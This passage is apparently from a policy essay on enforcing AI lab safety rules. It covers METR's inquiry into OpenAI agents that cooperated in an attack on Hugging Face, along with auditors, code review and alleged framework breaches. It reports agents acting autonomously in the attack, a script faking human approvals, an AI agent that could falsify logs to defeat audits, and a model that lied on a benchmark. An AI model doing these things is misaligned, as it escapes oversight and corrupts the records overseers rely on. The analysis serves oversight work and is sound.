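The investigation also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, as OpenAI and METR had agreed. METR could explain how the agents cooperated and what they were trying to do, but its report doesn't cover the most important question for enforcement, which is whether OpenAI broke its own policies, as the state alleges. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

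METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI, METR could not run the main model, which the company had deactivated and encrypted after the attack.

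### Four ways to check a known lab

Someone has to know about an incident before anyone can investigate it. Scher proposes several routine checks for companies that inspectors already know about. He designed them for an international ban on some AI research, but four could also help enforce domestic rules.

**Resident auditors** would work full-time inside a lab, and the inspecting authority would choose them. Scher cites the precedent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. A resident auditor can find a breach on her own, for example by pulling a week of approvals and noticing how quickly they arrived. She can also confirm a report the same day without alerting the lab that someone has complained, because she routinely asks for logs. And she is a new witness whose salary doesn't depend on the lab. The main weakness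 is that a handful of auditors will miss most of what a large lab does. Over the years, they may also come to see its habits as normal.

**AI-assisted code review** can cover far more. A reviewing model that has the lab's published promises could flag the approval script on the day an engineer or an agent adds it to the code. It can also confirm a report by searching for similar scripts elsewhere. It produces a human witness only if somebody reads its findings, and a lab could defeat it by hiding some code from the model or tricking it.

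False alarms are a further problem. Suppose a lab makes 100,000 code changes a year and ten of them break a rule. A reviewer that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would produce nine correct warnings and about 1,000 false ones. Inspectors could work through a list that long, but they would need to understand the code, and a tip from an engineer would tell them where to start.

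**Record-keeping** mostly helps confirm a report. Scher would require labs to keep meeting notes, code changes and records of how they used computing power, and to hand over a selection on request. He considers this easier to introduce than resident auditors but weaker as evidence. Someone has to read the records to find a breach, and a lab can leave embarrassing decisions out of the minutes. Record-keeping adds few witnesses, though the staff who maintain the records may notice what is missing.

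Scher mentions one remedy for later tampering, a cryptographically signed ledger of the lab's code. Every time the code changed, the lab would record a fingerprint calculated from the new version. If someone rewrote the history afterward, the fingerprints would no longer match. But the ledger can't show that an entry was true when the lab made it. If the script recorded each approval under a human supervisor's name, the ledger would preserve the false name.

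**Compliance statements signed by several employees** reveal a violation only if a signatory objects. Their main effect is to create witnesses. An employee who must sign that humans approve every training run has a reason to ask how the approvals work, and her colleagues have a reason to answer carefully. After a report, an investigator has at least five signatories to interview, and comparing their answers may show who knew about any violation. The statement fails if the lab picks signatories who know little, or words it so loosely that everyone can sign it honestly. Criminal penalties for a false statement would make people more careful, but might also lead lawyers to draft one that commits the signatories to almost nothing.

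These checks don't require a whistleblower, but each works better with one. They also make a breach harder to hide. Baker and colleagues point out that a company trying to defeat technical checks usually needs people's help, and any of those people may report it. A manager who needs someone to falsify the approval log before an audit has to trust that person not to report it. This advantage shrinks if an AI agent can falsify the log instead.

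### The evaluators now inside the labs

An embedded evaluator is the closest existing thing to a resident auditor. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to its staff and systems, and OpenAI promised to match it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic's first major step came on 15 October, when the company announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools.

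The terms are better than those METR had at OpenAI in the summer. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, the six have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic is creating three tiers, and most evaluators will have less freedom.

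| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | A narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions that the evaluator may dispute |
| Third, which METR has | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This could matter as much as the laptops because, after OpenAI dismissed researchers who had worked with outside safety groups, an employee at any lab might hesitate to answer an evaluator's question unless she knows her employer approves.

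METR used its access to publish its November investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so Anthropic has delivered at least part of what it promised. OpenAI has included METR in a pilot for outside researchers, but it is too early to tell whether the pilot will become the continuing access that OpenAI pledged.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and that big banks have teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He has a point about numbers, but the bigger difference is legal authority. Unlike a bank, Anthropic can choose its examiners and end their access. METR can publish what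 it finds, but it can't compel testimony or impose a penalty.

An evaluator's financial ties to the lab are another difficulty. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies were already business partners. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the lab it assesses.

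METR doesn't take payment from labs for such assessments, but it still depends on their goodwill. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies made it more reluctant to contest redactions. In its Hugging Face report, METR says it worried that a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its judgments about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but a regulator with a legal right to enter labs would not have to consider whether a harsh report might reduce its access.

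Illinois will be the first real test of that in the United States when its outside audits begin in 2028, unless Congress preempts them. How much the auditors find will depend on what they have to check. Auditors who only confirm that a lab has published a framework covering the required topics will never open an approval log, but they would probably find the script in the first year if they picked promises from the framework and asked for evidence that the lab kept each one.

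### A breach alleged from public documents

Some suspected breaches can be found without an auditor or a whistleblower. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged, based on documents OpenAI had published, that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards.

The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving the company or sabotaging its work. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had triggered the requirement for them by classifying the model as a "High" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. In its safety report for the model, OpenAI acknowledged that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework calls for. It maintained that the requirement covers only models that can also act independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous"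 and promised to clarify it.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked this independence, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no court is known to have ruled on the claim.

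The public documents are enough to justify an investigation. They show what OpenAI promised, how it classified the model and what it admits was missing. They don't settle whether it broke the law, because that depends on what the promise meant and what the model could do. An insider could supply decisive evidence, such as staff messages. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. Messages showing that staff treated the safeguards as mandatory in December, and adopted the narrower reading only when the safeguards turned out not to be ready, would badly damage the company's defense, but the messages could also support it by showing that the framework's drafters had always intended the narrower reading.

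The argument resumed after the Hugging Face attack. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that the model behind the attack clearly could act independently for long periods, and asked where its safeguards were. This strongly challenges OpenAI's handling of the later model, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February. Johnston also thought the attack met the framework's "Critical" threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. He accepted that OpenAI could dispute this, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones OpenAI's agents exploited might not qualify.

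A numerical limit leaves less room for this kind of argument. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of several such disputes, describes a rule that xAI adopted in August 2025. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on that benchmark. Anyone could compare the two figures, and xAI was left to argue that the rule didn't apply to a coding model.

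A company can also avoid such comparisons by choosing which document is binding. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. She describes the framework, which is legally binding, as much less detailed, with risk levels but no required safeguards for each. If she is right, an Anthropic employee could report a clear breach of the voluntary policy that doesn't violate SB 53. An auditor who checked only the binding framework would probably find no violation.

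### Whether auditors would make insiders secondary

People who favor audits can argue that a good auditor doesn't need an employee brave enough to come forward. The auditor has a right to see the records, checks them whether or not anyone complains, and doesn't risk losing equity or friends. On this view, whistleblowers are a stopgap until the law provides for inspection. Others reply that auditors see only what a lab's staff show them, so insiders will always matter more.

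Auditors can probably catch violations without a whistleblower when a rule is clear and leaves a complete log. Suppose a person must approve each training run. If a script approves every run instead, any sample of approvals will expose it. If the script approves only one run in 100, an auditor who checks 50 approvals at random has about a 39% chance of including one of the script's, and she would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance. Software could check the whole log instead. A tip from an engineer to look at the runs between two and four in the morning would save time but wouldn't be necessary.

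An auditor can also judge a lab's reasoning without a tip. METR (2026) needed expertise but no confidential source to find that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

The second view is stronger when the evidence isn't in the records the auditor receives. A random sample of the approval log won't include runs on a cluster that doesn't use the log. It also won't show that an executive told staff in a meeting to read a safety promise narrowly. METR's experience at OpenAI fits both views. Its researchers recognized that their first set of transcripts was incomplete, which takes skill and persistence, but they needed OpenAI's staff to explain how the data had been put together and to supply the rest.

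Audits would therefore reduce how often enforcement depends on an employee coming forward first. Auditors would still need employees to answer questions truthfully and mention things they haven't been asked about. A legislature that requires audits could protect those conversations by making the auditor a permitted recipient of whistleblower reports, so that an engineer could point the auditor to the right log without first going to the Attorney General.
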